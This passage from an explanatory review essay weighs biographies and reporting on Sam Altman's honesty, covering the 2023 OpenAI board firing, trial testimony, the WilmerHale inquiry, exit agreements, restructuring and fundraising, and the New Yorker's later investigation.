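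Toner puts more of the blame on Murati. Toner testified that Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an obvious interest in this version. But if she is right, the board stayed silent to protect someone who could have let it speak at any point that weekend.

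Murati's own explanation is that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust and that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She repeated this at a conference in June 2026, saying that the company would probably have broken up if she had not acted, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. She could consistently believe that Altman was sometimes deceptive and that firing him on a Friday, without an explanation, would wreck the company. Her decision to let her colleagues keep believing she had played no part in the firing is harder to defend.

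Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to leave, and Nadella's offer made the threat credible because they would all still have jobs. Murati's signature came first. The board had meanwhile replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and the signatories listed this among their complaints.

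The directors made things worse for themselves. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, contrary to its mission, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever remembers her putting it more bluntly. There is an argument for this in principle, because a nonprofit set up to make AI safe shouldn't preserve its subsidiary in all circumstances. But it had no chance of winning over several hundred people whose jobs and shares were at stake.

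Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter too. By Monday morning, Murati was texting a Microsoft executive that the board was close to resigning. Altman returned later that week.

### Dishonesty or safety?

Altman's allies blamed the firing on effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them think advanced AI could kill everyone. Hagey's excerpt opens with Peter Thiel warning Altman over dinner that effective altruists had convinced half the company and would destroy it. Mowshowitz doesn't doubt that Thiel said this, but he thinks the scene misleads readers, because the rest of Hagey's article shows a board reacting to ordinary misconduct by a chief executive.

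The testimony mostly supports him. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Murati called her concerns "completely management related". None of the four directors is reported to have said they fired Altman to stop a particular model or slow the company down.

Some evidence points the other way. On the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled Toner as the most supportive, though the talks were extremely brief and he did not know which side started them. OpenAI's lawyer raised Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder with family ties to Anthropic's founders, in the deposition. Murati texted Altman that the directors just didn't want his "hand on agi".

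The merger talks with Anthropic reveal little about why the directors acted on the Thursday before. By the time of the talks, the board had lost its chief executive and faced losing its staff, so it needed someone to run the company, and Anthropic's leaders had worked at OpenAI. But Mowshowitz separates honesty from safety too sharply. Three of the alleged deceptions were about safety reviews, and McCauley testified that she doubted the board's oversight was meaningful at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". The directors might have tolerated the same evasions at an ordinary company. They cared about Altman's candour because they expected to depend on his word about dangerous systems.

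### Altman's defence

After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his firing, with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, overseeing the work. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found the old board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. WilmerHale judged that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

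This gives Altman only limited support, because a finding that the directors didn't have to fire him is compatible with most of what they accused him of, and the part about motive agrees with Mowshowitz. OpenAI also published only a summary. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, the investigators briefed Taylor and Summers orally and wrote no report, and six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. Zilis complained at the trial that the public had never learned what really happened. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

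Sutskever's change of heart is also weaker support for Altman than it looks. He publicly regretted taking part in the firing, and he thinks the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. But he testified that he backed Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He did not say that he had been wrong about Altman. Sutskever has financial interests on both sides. He now runs a competing laboratory, but he also told the court that he held about $7 billion of OpenAI stock, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Criticising its chief executive under oath could therefore have hurt him financially.

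Altman testified the day after Sutskever. He rejected his former colleagues' description of him and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit the following week because he had brought it too late, so it never ruled on whether Altman had been honest with his board.

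## Hagey's verdict on Altman compared with Karen Hao's

Hagey and Hao had each reached a verdict on Altman a year before the trial. Both concluded that people who work closely with him tend to stop trusting him, but they disagree about why this keeps happening and how responsible he is for OpenAI's problems.

### A salesman who avoids conflict

Hagey's verdict is milder than Hao's. She finds that people lost trust in Altman in the same way at Loopt, Y Combinator and OpenAI, and traces this to two of his traits. He is a superb salesman, so he talks about what he hopes to build as though it were nearly finished. He also hates conflict, so he tells people what they want to hear, and they feel deceived when they compare notes. In interviews about the book, she called this a typical critique of people with his skills.

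She is right that founders often attract this complaint, since they raise money for things that don't exist yet. But most founders who exaggerate don't have as many people act on the complaint as Altman did. Senior colleagues tried to remove him at two companies, and his departure from a third organisation in between is disputed.

The Economist objected that Hagey "explains away" some of Altman's behaviour as aversion to conflict and the usual Silicon Valley haste, and that she appeared to believe the quest for superintelligent AI justified the means. The second charge seems unfair, because explaining why a man misleads people is different from approving of it, and Hagey published most of the evidence against him.

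The first charge is stronger, because some of that evidence doesn't fit Hagey's explanation and supports a harsher verdict than hers. Transformer quotes a passage in which Murati tells Toner that Altman would first "say whatever he needed to say" to get his way and, if that failed, would "undermine you or destroy your credibility". A man who hates conflict might well do the first, but destroying a colleague's credibility is a way of fighting. The same goes for the false remark about McCauley, if he made it.

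### Her forecast about investors

Hagey also blamed OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a company that depended on investors' money. She considered this structure unstable, and the week of the firing supports her view. In 2025 she predicted that the instability would deter investors.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The change removed the cap on investors' returns, but the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the directors. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost. David Remnick, the New Yorker's editor, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that no company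 had ever raised more. In June OpenAI announced that it had filed to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026).

In Hagey's defence, investors did worry about the old structure. SoftBank, which led the 2025 funding round, had reserved the right to invest less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. OpenAI raised the largest sums only after the change, so nobody knows how much it could have raised without restructuring.

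The company has had more trouble since the summer, but little of it clearly supports her. Within weeks of the filing, OpenAI was considering delaying the listing until 2027. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) attributed this to Altman holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation, while TMTPost's *OpenAI 倾向于等到 2027 年再上市* cited volatile markets and the company's still unusual structure. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that some investors had reduced their commitments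 because of a general sell-off in AI companies.

Even the reduced valuation is almost 50% higher than in March, so investors are hardly shunning the company. Hagey may still be right that the structure is unstable. Investors can tolerate a board that might act against their interests if they expect to win a fight with it, and November 2023 gave them good reason to expect that.

### Hao's case against Altman and the industry

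Hao had a worse relationship with OpenAI than Hagey did, and for longer. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that Hao wrote the first major profile of the company, for MIT Technology Review, and that OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. When she was working on her book, OpenAI's communications team invited her to interview employees at the San Francisco headquarters, then withdrew the invitation. She still interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, and backed up their accounts with company memos, Slack messages and conversations with dozens of competitors and critics.

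This method risks a biased sample, because people who agree to talk to a reporter their company is avoiding are probably unhappier than the rest of the staff. The memos and messages reduce that risk, since they were not written for Hao.

Hao's verdict on Altman is severe. In the passages that Transformer quotes, she writes that he had manipulated and lied to people "so habitually" that he sometimes said things he did not seem to believe. Several senior executives had described his behaviour as "abuse and manipulation". He apparently lied to the board even while it was confronting him about lying, and she thinks he was working to prevent the directors from ever checking him. Hagey portrays Altman as avoiding quarrels, while Hao thinks he wants power and is getting rid of the people who might limit it.

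But Altman is only part of Hao's subject. She argues that OpenAI and its rivals behave like the European colonial empires. In her account, the companies promise abundance for everyone and use that promise to justify taking data, labour, land and water from people who have little say. Most of the wealth goes to a few companies and individuals in the United States.

Hao attributes this to the pursuit of scale. OpenAI's researchers had found "scaling laws", regularities in how a model's performance improves with its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. A company that relies entirely on these laws always needs more of all three. To show who is harmed by this, Hao went to half a dozen countries. In Nairobi she met Mophat Okinyi, whose job at a contractor called Sama was to review 15,000 pieces of sexual text a month, much of it about the abuse of children,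 so that OpenAI could train its filters. He earned less than $13 a day and became depressed. In Chile and Uruguay she met activists fighting data centres planned for places that were short of water.

Deck found the argument compelling, although he noticed that Hao often sets it aside to return to intrigue at the San Francisco office. Other reviewers liked it less. The Economist thought the comparison with empires went too far, and a New Yorker review found her case overheated. Transformer, the harshest, called her parallels with slavery and colonialism distasteful and her economics one-sided. It also complained that she dismisses AGI because nobody can define intelligence, when OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

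The critics are mostly right about Hao's comparison to empires. What happened to Okinyi is a disturbing story about bad pay and a harmful job, and calling it imperial doesn't make it clearer. Empires also ruled by force, whereas in Uruguay Daniel Pena, a scholar in Montevideo, sued the environment ministry to make it disclose how much water a proposed data centre would use, and won in 2023. That data centre was also Google's, so the case belongs in a book about the whole industry but is not evidence about Altman. An honest chief executive could have hired Sama and built in the same deserts, so readers can reject the empire argument and still accept everything Hao reports about Altman's lying.

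### Where the two books agree

Transformer found that Hao corroborates nearly everything in Hagey's book and often adds to it. According to The Economist, both authors say that Altman's deputies and directors lost faith in him because he told them conflicting stories and would not give straight answers about his and OpenAI's investments. Their agreement is reassuring because Hagey had access to Altman and Hao did not. However, few people witnessed most of these events, and both authors probably relied on many of the same witnesses.

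Hagey and Hao disagree partly about whether Altman believes his own false statements. Mark Jacobstein, who worked with him at Loopt, thought that what Altman imagined became true to him. According to The Verge, Sue Yoon, a former board member, told the New Yorker much the same about his sales pitches and used the word "fecklessness". If they are right, many of his false statements weren't strictly lies, because he believed them when he made them. Hao thinks he sometimes didn't believe what he was saying.

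No biographer can settle whether Altman is an over-enthusiastic salesman or is deliberately escaping supervision. The board couldn't rely on what he said in either case, but the difference affects how it should respond. A board can manage an over-enthusiastic salesman by getting things in writing and checking them with his colleagues, whereas it has to replace someone who is deliberately escaping supervision.

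Hao's remedies are smaller AI models built for particular tasks, fair wages for the people who label data, and an end to data centres that use up scarce resources. She regards the heads of rival companies as part of the same struggle for power, so replacing Altman with one of them would not address her main complaint. Hagey's diagnosis points instead to who controls OpenAI and what they can do when they stop believing its chief executive.

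### The exit agreements

Documents allow a closer comparison on one episode. In May 2024 several important people, including Sutskever, left OpenAI and said almost nothing about why. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, found a reason for their silence. OpenAI had been giving departing employees an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company, or even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some could be worth millions of dollars.

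Altman answered in a post on X, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes in part. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it, which he said should never have been there. He wrote "this is on me" and added "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

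A few days later Vox published some of the paperwork, including incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed these documents, which contained several passages giving the company sweeping power to take equity back.

Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. But Hasnain, a blogger who quotes the Vox article, points out that Kwon had himself signed a letter with plain instructions for a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units.

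OpenAI also pressed people to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused and sought legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. After Vox's story came out, OpenAI removed the clauses and released former staff from most of their obligations. This probably helped both biographers, who needed those people to talk.

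Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, but it is a poor defence, because most departing employees gave in and signed, so the company had no need to carry out the threat. His claim of ignorance is harder to assess. His signature proves that he had the chance and the responsibility to know about the power to take equity. But he may not have read the passages, since chief executives sign many long legal documents, and he may not have known what his staff were telling departing employees.

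Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew about the practice and how involved he was in it (reported by Fortune, 2025). Markov now works at Anthropic, a competitor. He was in a position to know what Altman told the staff, but not necessarily what Altman had known beforehand.

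Transformer prefers Hagey's book to Hao's overall, for its tighter focus and its history of the technology industry. Its main criticism is that Hagey is sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, especially in her account of this affair, which Hao treats as another example of him lying.

The criticism of Hagey is fair. Vox had published the signed documents a year before her book came out, so her account should not end with Altman's denial. Hao goes somewhat beyond the evidence in the other direction. The documents show that Altman either signed away his employees' security without reading what he was signing or was untruthful about it afterwards, but not which.

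### What he believes about extinction

Haggstrom instead complains that Hagey never explains what Altman thinks about the chance that AI will kill everyone. Altman used to talk about this freely. Before he founded OpenAI, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and signed an open letter about the risk of extinction. After the firing, he went quiet on the subject. Haggstrom wants to know whether Altman had seen new evidence that the technology was safe or had just realized that such talk was bad for business.

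Hagey's chapters on Altman's father help explain Altman's optimism, but not why he built something he had said might end the world. This is a real gap in a book called *The Optimist*. Hagey seems to have tried to fill it, since she asked Altman about the arms race and he gave an evasive answer.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the New Yorker, have since suggested a partial answer. On WNYC Studios, Marantz said the researchers best able to build advanced AI were among the people most frightened of it. By many accounts, Altman had to tell them he was as scared as they were to recruit them. Saying so also distinguished OpenAI from Google, which he could present as racing for profit. By 2024 he had his researchers and needed investors and friendly politicians, to whom that message was less useful.

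The timing fits, but a person can sincerely fear something yet mention it only when it is useful. Haggstrom himself noticed that Altman still occasionally lets a worry slip. In July 2025, after a new model finished a coding project for him in five minutes, Altman posted that he was "not sure how i feel about it".

### Farrow and Marantz's investigation

Farrow and Marantz published their article in April 2026, after a year and a half of reporting. They interviewed more than a hundred people close to Altman and spoke to Altman himself over a dozen times. They also obtained the memos Sutskever had written for the board.

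Farrow praised both Hagey and Hao in his interview with The Verge, but said there had still been no definitive understanding of "the actual alleged proof points" against Altman, or of why they had stayed hidden. He has a point about the documents, since an accusation is much easier to judge when you can read it. But Hagey had already published many of the specific allegations, and the memos prove only what Sutskever told the directors, much of it second-hand.

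Farrow and Marantz's conclusion is less dramatic than the article's reputation. On WNYC Studios, Marantz said there was no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small episodes that convinced people like Sutskever that they couldn't trust Altman with such a powerful technology. Some were trivial. Altman apparently told colleagues he was a champion table tennis player, but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. He says this was probably a joke.

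Others are more serious. When Farrow asked whether WilmerHale had briefed anyone besides Taylor and Summers on its findings, Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had been briefed. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters this was a lie, though Farrow acknowledged in The Verge that Altman might have been misinformed. If OpenAI goes public, its shareholders may also want to see the findings.

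The article also bears on Altman's claim that he has at least partly outgrown the habit. One prominent investor, who had given Altman the benefit of the doubt after the firing, told the reporters that nobody had since taken him "out behind the woodshed" as thoroughly as he needed. Marantz gave a recent example on WNYC Studios. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government retaliated. Altman publicly said he stood with Anthropic while privately negotiating to take over the contract. He could have admired Anthropic's limits and wanted its business without contradiction, but Anthropic would have been unwise to count on his support.

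Many of the people they interviewed called Altman a liar, and some used words like "sociopath", while others defended him. Farrow himself leans towards a milder view, describing Altman as "not that Machiavellian" and as a people pleaser who was beginning to reckon with the harm this had done him. His view of how often Altman misleads people is close to Hao's, but his explanation for it is closer to Hagey's.

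Farrow's remedies differ from Hagey's and Hao's. He told The Verge that governments could require safety tests before companies release their most powerful models, make companies keep written records of internal investigations, and protect employees who report dangers. These measures would work reasonably well whether Altman is a schemer or merely agreeable, because they don't depend on anyone believing him.

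Altman responded on his blog on 10 April, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called the New Yorker article "incendiary", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He also apologised to people he had hurt and said he had made "a lot of mistakes", including his fear of conflict and his behaviour in confrontations with the old board, as Kotova reported. This is close to the explanation Hagey had given a year earlier, which is the most charitable one available to him.
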